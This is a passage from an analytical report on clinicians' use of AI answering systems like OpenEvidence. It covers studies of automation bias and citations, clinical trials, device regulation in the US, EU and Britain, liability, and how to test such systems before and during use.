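Both companies criticized the study. UpToDate said that the sample was limited, the results couldn't be reproduced, and the study had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. The complaint about reproducibility is fair, because the researchers published their rubric and some sample questions but not the full set. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper, saying that the researchers had wanted access to its system to build a competing product and had published the paper after being refused.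 Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. A conflict of interest is a reason to repeat the comparison, but it doesn't show that the twelve physicians ranked the answers wrongly.

Feng and colleagues found the opposite two weeks later, with OpenEvidence ahead of the general models. OpenEvidence sent out the study's surveys and paid the physicians who rated the answers. But the researchers released their questions as a public benchmark, Real-POCQi, so outsiders can repeat the test with their own raters.

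The two studies took their questions from different sources, and different people ran the surveys, which may be enough to explain why the results disagree. In both studies, physicians compared answers side by side with no patient waiting, a limitation that a larger sample would not fix. A doctor at work sees one answer and has to decide whether to follow it.

### Why a doctor may miss the mistake

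Clinicians are a weak final safeguard for several reasons, the most obvious being that they have little time to check answers. Companies and hospitals often treat them as one because a doctor can check the references and remains responsible for the decision.

Around 2000, John Ely and colleagues watched 103 family physicians at work and recorded 1,101 of their questions. As Common Sense Family Doctor recounts, the physicians looked for answers to only 36% of them and spent less than two minutes on each, on average. A doctor today with two minutes to check an answer that cites six papers would have 20 seconds per paper, even without reading the answer itself. That is enough time to confirm that a paper exists and has a relevant title, but most of the failed citations in BioGen's results would pass that check because the papers were real and the problem was in their content.

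No published study seems to report how often clinicians open the references. OpenEvidence could presumably count the clicks. Without that figure, a company can't show that its references work as a safeguard.

Good experience with a product also makes checking less likely. Gesund.at reports that physicians asked OpenEvidence an average of 37 questions per active month. If one answer in 100 were seriously misleading, a physician asking at that rate would see one about every three months, after reading around 100 good answers. Few people would still be opening every reference by then.

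*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes readers more likely to accept bad advice, but found no study that tested this directly. Chanda and colleagues cite work in which adding references to an answer raised people's stated trust in it, even when the researchers had chosen the references at random. Those people were not medical experts, and people who say they trust an answer may not act on it.

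### Experiments with wrong advice

Several experiments have tested automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, by deliberately giving doctors bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious planted errors. Those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

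About 30% of the participants didn't consult ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did was probably larger than the group average. The course clearly didn't prevent the drop, and it is unknown whether it helped at all because the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

The clearest figures come from radiology. In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested score on a standard scale, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right score.

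| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't apply directly to written answers, because a suggested score comes with no reasons to examine and real products may be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. But participants came to trust the suggestions over the first ten cases, much as a doctor comes to trust a reliable product after using it for months.

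Explaining an AI's advice may not help clinicians much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Showing them a visual explanation of the advice did not remove the effect.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate that looks much lower. Pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate and could change their minds. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. The chance of being misled by a wrong estimate must have been higher than 7%, because the 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong from the start. The advice corrected 29 mistakes, fewer than the 38 it caused.

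In the same study, pathologists under time pressure accepted wrong advice about as often as the others, but their errors were larger. The researchers relied on descriptive statistics for this comparison because so few assessments changed, so it is only weak evidence of how time pressure affects decisions on a ward.

### When a reference seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues' experiment most closely resembles the use of a product like OpenEvidence, because physicians saw references beside each answer. The 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. For every question, they chose an answer on their own, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their choice. The errors were CORA's own rather than planted by the researchers, and the study invitation didn't mention that some answers would be wrong.

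With help, the physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 improved. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When CORA disagreed with them, however, their response depended heavily on whether they thought its sources supported its answer.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
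| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The right-hand column shows that when physicians looked at the sources and found no support, they almost always rejected CORA's wrong answers, so references can work as a safeguard. But physicians also rejected many correct answers that had bad citations, which better citations would help prevent.

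The left-hand column shows that when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues argue that physicians did not reliably distinguish a source about the right disease or drug from one that proved the answer. They conclude that a citation that is on topic but doesn't establish the claim may be more dangerous than no citation.

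That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The figures for wrong advice are based on 48 decisions, and the physicians judged for themselves whether the sources supported the answers. A doctor who was already wavering may have been more inclined both to see support in a source and to change the answer. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign good citations, bad citations or no citations to both right and wrong answers.

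Some of the 11.8-point gain in accuracy may have come from reconsidering the question, because every physician answered first without help and then with CORA. Nobody used a guideline or an ordinary search engine instead, so the study doesn't show that CORA is better than those.

The study was in some ways easier than real work, because the physicians had to look at every source, the software highlighted the relevant sentences, and no patient was waiting. Chanda and colleagues suggest that products could require an explicit check before a doctor revises a decision. Their experiment came close to this, since the physicians had to rate each source before continuing, and 15 of the 23 decisions still went wrong. They also propose warning doctors when the search finds only weak evidence. This seems more promising because it gives doctors information they may not get from reading the sources.

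### What doctors would do without the tool

The risk of wrong advice from an answering system should be compared with what happens without one, when doctors may also lack the right answer. The family physicians in Ely's study never looked for answers to nearly two-thirds of their questions. When they did look, they relied mostly on colleagues and printed material, and consulted a computer only ten times.

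Searching has improved since then, but it is still slow. Common Sense Family Doctor describes a 2022 study of 31 generalist physicians in which online resources could answer 93% of clinical questions. For 32% of the questions, finding the answer took more than five minutes, which is too long during most appointments. The greatest benefit of an answering system may therefore be that doctors look up what they would otherwise have guessed.

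An invented example shows how large this benefit could be. Suppose a doctor has 100 questions and would answer 64 of them from memory instead of looking them up. If memory is right 80% of the time, the doctor makes about 13 mistakes on those questions. If the doctor instead always followed a system that is right 95% of the time, there would be about three. Even blind trust would be an improvement, unless the system's three mistakes included a fatal overdose and the doctor's 13 were all minor.

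If a doctor would have answered a question correctly, the system can only make the answer worse, so experts in the field have less to gain. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses significantly helped less experienced physicians but did not help specialists. When the model's output was biased, most of the benefit disappeared.

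Less experienced doctors are thus likely to gain the most from good answers, but the mammogram study suggests that they also lose the most from bad ones. They are also the heaviest users. According to Nonalgorithmic, physicians within ten years of graduation used OpenEvidence at 2.54 times the rate expected from their share of the workforce, and residents and fellows at 1.84 times. It is not yet known whether ready-made summaries help young doctors learn or spare them the effort through which they develop judgement, a question raised in the *JAMA* editorial. Finding out would take years of follow-up.

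Clinicians have traditionally asked colleagues for advice. In a randomised study reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), senior internal medicine physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they thought had written them. So doctors don't seem to defer to AI more than to people. But a colleague who knows the hospital may ask about kidney function before suggesting a dose, and will often admit to being unsure.

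Randomised trials comparing AI with conventional resources give mixed results and mostly used general chatbots on written cases. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, studied physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *AI Consilium*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a later trial on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

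Doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of these trials. This could mean that doctors reject good advice, as some did in the trial in *First, do NOHARM*. But written cases also favour the AI, because someone has already examined the patient and recorded everything relevant, which is much of a doctor's work in a clinic.

Studies of OpenEvidence itself suggest a more modest role. In one, physicians reviewed its recommendations for five primary care patients with common chronic conditions. They rated the recommendations highly but found that they generally supported the existing plan rather than changing it. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found the same pattern across the early research. Confirmation can save an anxious doctor time, but it improves care only if the doctor might otherwise have changed the plan for the worse, and it does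 harm if the plan was wrong.

Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that OpenEvidence is suited to simple lookups such as a drug dose, while a general model is better for a second opinion on a tricky case. This division makes sense only if OpenEvidence copies doses reliably, which the Wisconsin findings put in doubt.

### Trials with real patients

The best field evidence comes from Kenya, but it concerns a tool that reviews patient records rather than answering clinicians' questions. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Their tool, AI Consult, automatically reviews the electronic record at key moments, such as when the clinician enters a diagnosis or a treatment, and shows a green, yellow or red light. Green means no action is needed, yellow offers advice,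 and red requires the clinician to review the decision.

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits. The study covered 15 clinics and OpenAI funded it, according to UCSF's *Editor's Pick*. Several of the authors worked for Penda. Better notes may also explain part of the result. Reviewers working from records can mistake a poorly documented decision for a bad one, so a tool that improves documentation could appear to prevent more errors than it does.

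*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that looked at what happened to patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda facilities between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to use the electronic record with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

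Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to ReachMD. Documentation and treatment plans were better with the tool. Antibiotic-related costs were also lower, according to a second ReachMD summary. The lower costs could reflect fewer unnecessary antibiotics, a benefit that a 14-day measure of treatment failure could easily miss, but they could also reflect cheaper drugs.

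The trial was too small to show whether patients did better, since only about 200 had a treatment failure. If the groups were equal in size and the patients independent, the result is compatible with anything from about four fewer failures per 1,000 patients to eight more. The true range is wider because patients of the same clinician are not fully independent. epocrates reports that detecting a modest improvement in such clinics would take more than 100,000 patients.

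Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said that the technology "appears safe" and clearly improves parts of decision-making, but that turning this into measurable benefit is much harder. His point about benefit is well supported, but "appears safe" is somewhat generous. The trial can't rule out eight extra failures per 1,000 patients, so it can't rule out harm, and detecting very rare disasters would require an even larger trial.

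The results may also differ in richer countries. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a researcher who says the findings need testing where standards of care are already high. A hospital with specialists on site may have fewer simple errors for such a tool to prevent.

Even a clear success in Kenya would be weak evidence about answering systems. AI Consult can catch a mistake the clinician doesn't suspect, such as prescribing a drug to which the record shows an allergy. OpenEvidence can't help with that mistake, because a doctor who feels certain won't type a question. An answering system also depends on what the doctor types, while AI Consult can take the patient's age, medicines and test results from the record if someone has entered them.

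AI Consult comments on a decision the clinician has already made, so its main danger may be too many false alarms, which busy clinicians learn to ignore. An answering system often gives advice before the clinician has decided. If the answer omits a warning, the clinician may have no earlier plan to compare it with.

No comparable trial has measured how OpenEvidence affects patient outcomes. Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves outcomes. Rodman replied, in effect, that this asks too much of what is essentially a reference work, which nobody expects to affect outcomes directly. His argument has some merit, because medical schools don't run trials of textbooks. But a textbook gives every reader the same text, which experts have reviewed and can correct, while OpenEvidence answers each question with new text that no expert reads before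 the doctor does.

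## When the law treats an answering system as a medical device

The best time for an outsider to check an answering system is before its release, but the law mostly requires one only when the system is a medical device. The maker of a moderate- or high-risk device must usually show its safety evidence to a regulator or an authorised inspection body. If the product isn't a device, its maker can generally release it on its own judgement, even if many doctors will use it.

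### Four conditions in American law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the four conditions in the act. The maker must intend the software to meet all of them:

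1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results, published studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

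A system that searches papers and replies in text should easily meet conditions 1 and 2. It would fail condition 1 if doctors could upload a photograph of a rash for it to interpret. Condition 3 covers only software for professionals, so an exempt product can become a device if its maker offers it to patients.

The FDA also takes condition 3 to exclude software that gives one specific instruction instead of options, but in January 2026 it said it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had said that the previous guidance, from 2022, added limits that Congress never wrote. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA issued the new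 version without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. On 29 January the agency reissued it with a minor correction that removed a reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of condition 3, although urgency still counts under condition 4.

After public notice and comment, the US health secretary can end a type of software's exemption from the device rules by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must also publish a report every two years on the risks and benefits of exempt software, as the FDA explains. Both safeguards depend on someone noticing harm, but the device rules don't require makers of exempt software to report injuries.

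### What the clinician must be able to review

Condition 4 is the hardest for an answering system to meet. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling tell the clinician:

- what the product is for, who should use it and for which patients
- what information it needs, and of what quality
- how it reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies
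- what is known and unknown about the patient, such as a missing test result

References cover only part of this list. A doctor can open the trials cited in an answer about colchicine, but those trials don't show how often the system misreports trials. On a strict reading, the maker should therefore publish test results for the system's answers. However, the guidance isn't binding and permits other approaches that also allow independent review, so a company could argue that good references are enough.

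Access to the sources can affect whether software counts as a medical device, as two of the agency's examples show. In both, software ranks treatments by comparing a patient's record with a database of clinical studies. The cancer version is not a device, because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and shows which ones best match the patient. The depression version is a device, partly because its users can't get the full reports.

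This could be awkward for answering systems, which often work from abstracts and link to papers that many doctors would have to pay to read. The FDA doesn't explain whether such a link makes the full report available. A cautious company would pay for its users' access or rely on sources those users can already open.

### Three invented answers

Suppose a doctor asks whether colchicine prevents gout flares in patients who are starting allopurinol, a drug that lowers uric acid. The system summarises five trials and a guideline, with links and the size of each trial. This function probably does not make the system a medical device. The FDA's examples of exempt functions include providing reference information about a disease and matching a patient's details to published studies, provided that condition 4 is also met.

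The second answer is a dose for a named patient. The system reads the record of Margaret Hill, who is 82, weighs 55 kg and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. It replies, "Give apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day." Apixaban prevents clots, and this is half the usual dose. The drug's approved American label recommends the lower dose for patients with at least two of three features: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and raised blood creatinine.

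Although a recommended dose is a specific instruction, the FDA would probably not regulate the software as a medical device if the answer showed the drug's label and the patient's age and weight. The agency's exempt examples include recommendations that follow a drug's current label, and it is lenient when only one option is appropriate. It might decide differently if the system chose one of several reasonable doses without mentioning the others, or took the dose from studies it didn't identify.

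Whether software is legally a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. The dangerous dose that the Wisconsin pharmacists found is evidence of a fault in OpenEvidence, but it doesn't by itself make the software a medical device.

In the third case, a doctor at a small hospital enters a patient's symptoms and the radiologist's report on a head scan. The system replies, "Probable stroke. Transfer to the stroke centre now." Software intended to do this is a medical device. The FDA gives almost the same example and says the software fails condition 3 or 4, because it gives a specific instruction and the decision is urgent. A doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the instruction.

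One text box can produce all three answers. The company can state that its product is not for emergencies, which matters because the conditions depend on intended use. But that statement would be hard to defend if the company had advertised instant answers to emergency departments.

The FDA has not yet settled how it will regulate generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper that proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The agency stresses on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency left open which functions are devices at all. The FDA also asked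 whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for strong monitoring afterwards. Such an arrangement would not cover a literature summary, which would remain outside the device rules before and after release.

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to exclude from the new framework software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

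### Do citations make an answer reviewable?

The argument for citations is that clinicians are trained to judge evidence. A doctor who can see that a dose comes from the current label can judge it better than one who gets only a number from a colleague. Developers can also argue that nobody inspects a textbook or a search engine before release, and that device rules would slow improvements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

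Condition 4, however, concerns what a clinician could do with the sources, and the experiments suggest it is a weak safeguard. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. In its exempt examples, the FDA assumes that the clinician has "sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence, and it excludes urgent decisions from the exemption because clinicians lack time to review the basis for them. A doctor with two minutes between patients has much the same problem, even if the question is routine.

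Opening the references is also a poor way to find an omission. If the answer about apixaban left out an interaction with another of Margaret Hill's medicines, the label could still support every sentence in the answer. The FDA recognises that people who over-rely on software may fail to act because it didn't prompt them. The software in the FDA's cancer example partly addresses this by also displaying the warnings and contraindications from each drug's label. An answering system could do the same whenever it names a drug.

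Condition 4 should therefore require citations, but citations alone should not satisfy it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether they meet the condition. Developers of answering systems should do this testing routinely, and they should measure how often clinicians catch a wrong answer, which is harder than finding the link to a paper.

### Intended purpose in Europe and Britain

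Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745), software is also a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or treating disease in people. The label, instructions and advertising all count as evidence of that purpose, so a notice reading "for information only" won't do much to exempt software that its maker advertises as improving prescribing.

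Under the EU's software guidance, MDCG 2019-11, software must also do more than store, transmit or simply search for data, and do so for the benefit of individual patients, to count as a device. Software that only provides scientific literature or general treatment pathways is therefore not a device. A system that writes new text does more than a simple search, but a summary of colchicine trials isn't about a particular patient, while an answer giving the dose for Margaret Hill is. In 2017, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem and Philips France, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a device.

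Rule 11 of the regulation then sets the class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Before software in any of these classes goes on sale, a notified body (an independent organisation authorised by a government) must assess the maker's compliance. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed putting some software in lower classes.

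Great Britain applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which grew out of older EU directives. Whether software counts as a device again depends on its intended purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) usually treats decision-support software as a device if it applies automated reasoning, for example to calculate a dose, but not if it only reproduces reference material. Under the older classification rules, much of this software falls into Class I, so its makers declare their own compliance and register the product, and no outside body has to examine the evidence first. The MHRA has said it intends to move such software into a higher class. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

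The table gives the probable status of software intended to produce each of the three invented answers.

| Answer | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of colchicine trials | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Apixaban dose for a named patient | Exempt or not enforced, if the doctor can review the basis | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device, often Class I |
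| Urgent transfer for stroke | Device | Device, Class IIb or III | Device, Class I or IIa |

The EU, the United States and Great Britain differ most in how they regulate answers about drug doses. In the EU, a notified body would have to assess the product, while in the United States and Great Britain the company could often release it without outside review. A doctor may not notice the difference, because an answer that cites the drug's label looks the same in all three places.

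### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on those who make or use "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI to write answers is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, which it does for Class IIa and above. The maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. A hospital that uses the system must follow its instructions and assign competent people to oversee it.

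These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

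The duties may apply sooner to emergency products. The act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and the rules for that list start on 2 December 2027. Software intended to send stroke patients to another hospital could therefore be covered eight months before other devices.

The amendments could also lighten the duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which duties it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption may not last long for an answering system, since companies often replace the underlying language model. The amendments don't specify whether a new model counts as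 a significant change.

Lawmakers also narrowed the term "safety component" so that AI features that only assist users don't automatically face high-risk duties, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). This could help a company that adds an answering feature to a larger device, but not one whose answering system is itself the device, because the act covers such products separately.

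Much lighter duties apply to a system that only summarises literature. Its provider and any hospital that uses it must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amended rule doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in machine-readable form. Those with systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark identifies the text as AI-generated, which a doctor using such a product already knows.

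### Safety cases in the NHS

NHS England also has two safety standards that apply whether or not a health IT system is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the makers of these systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy them. Both must appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. They must also keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable.

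One hazard of an answering system is that it might omit a dose reduction for patients with kidney failure. The maker could respond by displaying the relevant part of the drug's label with every dose. The hospital would then have to consider its own circumstances, because a ward with a pharmacist who checks every prescription has a protection that a night clinic may lack. The same product can therefore be acceptable in the ward but not in the clinic.

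These standards come closer to covering literature summaries than the device rules do, and they make someone outside the manufacturer consider the risks before staff use the product. But the deploying organisation depends heavily on what the manufacturer tells it, and no regulator has to approve either safety case. The process also does little when a doctor signs up for a product alone and uses it on a personal phone, because the hospital may not know the product is in use.

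### Who may be liable for a wrong answer

Suppose a doctor follows a system's answer and prescribes daily methotrexate for arthritis, and the patient dies. The family might sue the doctor, the hospital or the company that made the system.

In American and British negligence cases, courts broadly ask whether the doctor met the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. Relying on the software is unlikely to be a complete defence, especially for a danger as well known as daily methotrexate. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and in the NHS the employing trust normally pays. The hospital could also be at fault for introducing the product carelessly, and a missing safety case would be useful evidence for the family.

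The family could sue the company under product liability, where they may not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. The company can reply that its answer is information, not a product, an argument that has worked for publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American appeals court rejected a product claim by two people who became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly on an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

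The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its recitals say that information is not a product. But an answering system, unlike a newspaper, writes a new reply for each doctor and may use the patient's details, so courts will have to decide how to treat a dose that software has worked out for one patient. Under the directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A company that wrongly treats its system as exempt from device law could therefore find it harder to defend a claim.

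In the United States, a company that avoids device status also gives up a possible defence against claims under state law. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal approval of the highest-risk devices blocks many of these claims, and exempt software does not have that approval.

Condition 4 may also help companies defend themselves when a patient is injured. To qualify for the exemption, a company must intend that clinicians will not rely primarily on its recommendations. It can later point to that stated intention and blame the doctor for relying on the recommendations. The family's lawyers could respond that the company did encourage such reliance, citing any advertisement that promised to save doctors the time it takes to read the papers.

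In October 2026, provider groups asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They have a good case, since a hospital can't inspect a company's training data or search index. But a rule limited to devices would not cover the literature summaries that doctors may use most.

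No court in the United States, the EU or the UK seems to have decided a case about a clinician who followed a wrong answer from one of these systems, so it is unknown whether reasonable care includes opening the references. If it does, many doctors who use these products on a busy day may be falling short of it. Otherwise, companies will find it harder to argue that a link to the source was sufficient warning.

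## The evidence and monitoring needed before and during clinical use

Because companies can release many answering systems without outside review, hospitals often have to decide for themselves what evidence to require. The steps in the table run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. They resemble the pathway that *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes for software that helps choose heart drugs.

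| Step | Faults it can reveal | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| State the users, questions and exclusions | Uses that nobody has tested | The company can't say what the system is not for |
| List hazards and their severity | Dangers without a safeguard | A potentially fatal hazard has no safeguard or no test |
| Test on real questions | Omissions, unsupported statements, misleading answers | An unexplained severe error, or too few questions to rule out an unacceptable rate |
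| Run the system without showing its answers | Trouble with vague questions, gaps in the index | More severe errors than in the test |
| Trial it with clinicians | Automation bias, misread answers, lost time | More severe mistakes than with the usual resources |
| Release it in stages | Rare errors, unexpected uses, careless checking | A severe error that returns after a fix |

### Exclusions and hazards

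A hospital might start by limiting the system to doctors and pharmacists on adult wards, who can ask it about published evidence and drug labels but not about children or emergencies. Such exclusions do little unless the software enforces them. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from an MHRA programme that examines AI products together with their makers, describes TORTUS, which turns consultations into written notes. About 39% of its real notes showed signs of going beyond that purpose without active safeguards, and about 20% still did with them. Testers should therefore ask an answering system some excluded questions and check that it declines.

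The next step is a hazard log, which should track each hazard from detection to monitoring, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. The invented extract below uses the World Health Organization's five levels of harm (none, mild, moderate, severe and death), which *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also used to grade bad advice.

| Hazard | Worst likely harm | Safeguard | Test |
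|---|---|---|---|
| Daily instead of weekly methotrexate for arthritis | Death | Show the dosing section of the drug's label | Questions on drugs with more than one schedule |
| No warning against stopping metoprolol suddenly | Severe | Add fixed warnings whenever an answer names the drug | Questions about stopping drugs |
| Evidence from healthy kidneys applied to a patient on dialysis | Severe | Ask about kidney function | Pairs of questions that differ only in kidney function |
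| Reliance on a retracted trial | Moderate | Check each paper's status before display | Questions that a retracted trial matches well |
| No answer although the evidence exists | Mild, or severe if urgent | Link to the nearest guideline | One question in several wordings |

Makers of medical devices often score each hazard under ISO 14971, an international standard, by multiplying its severity by its likelihood. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* gives an example from SmartGuideline, a British system that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. GPT-4o, used for comparison, scored 9 (3 for severity times 3 for likelihood), while SmartGuideline scored 2.

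Multiplying severity by frequency can rank hazards in the wrong order. On five-point scales, a fatal error that almost never happens scores 5, while a moderate error of moderate frequency scores 9. Severity should depend only on the hazard, because a wrong dose is just as dangerous whether or not it turned up in the test. The assessors instead gave SmartGuideline's false statements the lowest severity score because they had found none.

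### How many answers to grade

Clinicians should grade every test answer for severity and count severe errors separately, because a plain error rate counts them the same as harmless ones. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that 48.3% of a system's failures would have caused no harm and 43.5% only mild harm. One failure was potentially severe because the system advised stopping verapamil immediately, without recognising that the patient needed it to control heart rate.

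Systems that do well overall can still do badly on severe errors. *GlobalDentBench* (2026) graded 19,080 answers from 12 models to questions about dental cases and found 31% unsafe. The models ranked differently on severe errors than on milder ones. Average scores also hide severe errors. In *RESPClinBench* (2026), a test on lung disease, among answers about COPD flare-ups, those that posed a serious medical risk still averaged 48 points, compared with 68 for the others.

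A test with no severe errors is reassuring only if it is large enough. If severe errors occur at a true rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

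| Answers without a severe error | Upper bound on the error rate | Severe errors per million answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 117,000 |
| 80 | 3.7% | 37,000 |
| 280 (BioASQ's new questions in 2026) | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| 436 (SmartGuideline's later test) | 0.7% | 7,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The row for 24 answers matches a real result. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, assessors found no inaccuracy or safety risk in 24 answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking. Even so, the model's true fault rate on such questions could be more than one in ten.

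Small tests can miss errors that are fairly common. Serious risks appeared in 1.44% of the answers about COPD in *RESPClinBench*. At that rate, a test of 80 answers has about a 31% chance of finding none.

Even testing 3,000 answers is not enough to rule out a large number of severe errors at OpenEvidence's scale. Clinicians sent it roughly 270 million questions in two and a half years. If one answer in 10,000 had contained a severe error, there would have been 27,000 such answers, but a test of 3,000 would have had a 74% chance of finding none. Doctors would presumably have caught some of these errors.

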